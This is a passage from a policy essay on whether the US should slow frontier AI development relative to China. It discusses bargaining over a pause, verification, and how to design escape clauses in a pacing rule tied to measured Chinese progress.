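These positions differ most on how long safety work will take. If it needs no extra time, any slowdown wastes part of the lead. If it needs many years, as Lifland believes, no plausible American lead is long enough, and an agreement with China becomes necessary however hard it is to verify. The length of the lead matters mainly for estimates in between, such as Amodei's. By his figures, the US could gain 6 to 12 months by using up its whole lead, less than the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. His plan therefore works only if the export controls lengthen the lead, Chinese developers slow down when American ones do, or the US reaches an agreement with China.

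They also disagree about bargaining. Pausing first would use up some of the US lead during the talks, and China might see no reason to make concessions in return for something the US had already given. Lifland answers that China has little reason to trust an American offer to slow down while American companies are accelerating. A short pause with a fixed end date would test his claim while limiting how much of the lead is lost. If six months of talks meant losing six months of progress, a 12-month lead would fall by half, whereas a 60-day pause would use up about a sixth of it.

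Opinion divides less neatly over verification, because someone who thinks cheating would go undetected could conclude either that the US should press ahead or that it should first spend heavily on inspection. The second conclusion is more useful to a drafter, because the computing logs and embedded evaluators that a domestic rule needs would also be the first things an American negotiator could offer to show other countries.

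### Escape clauses

A legislature worried about China may accept a pacing rule only if the rule loosens when its country's lead gets too short. Such a clause also gives companies less reason to ignore the rule in a crisis, but it gives the rule's opponents a reason to claim that China has caught up.

This has happened before in American politics. In the late 1950s, officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" and predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, US intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25.

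A calculation shows why rumour is a poor trigger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in any given quarter that China has closed the gap, and that alarming reports appear 80 percent of the time when it has and 30 percent of the time when it hasn't. An alarming report then raises the chance that the gap has closed to only 23 percent. Suppose also that an independent test detects a closed gap 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If it also finds that the gap has closed, the chance rises to 84 percent.

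The clause should therefore depend on a measurement by a named body such as CAISI, using tests chosen before the rule takes effect. One score isn't enough, because the error ranges on Epoch AI's scale can overlap even for models more than three months apart. Requiring the same result on several kinds of test, for two different models, would make a false alarm less likely. If outsiders can't test a Chinese model, the government would have to rely on intelligence. The rule could then require two agencies to agree, and let a court or a congressional committee see the classified evidence.

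If a Chinese developer caught up by stealing an American company's weights or distilling its model, the right response would be better security. A clause that shortened that company's wait in response would give companies a reason to guard their models less carefully.

When the trigger is met, the clause should loosen only the requirements that make the country lose its lead. A regulator might cut a 60-day waiting period to 30 days, but it should keep the requirement that a developer can contain and switch off its own model, because a Chinese advance doesn't make an American model safer. The relief could expire after 90 days unless a named official publishes a new measurement. If it expired, the full waiting period would return without a vote.
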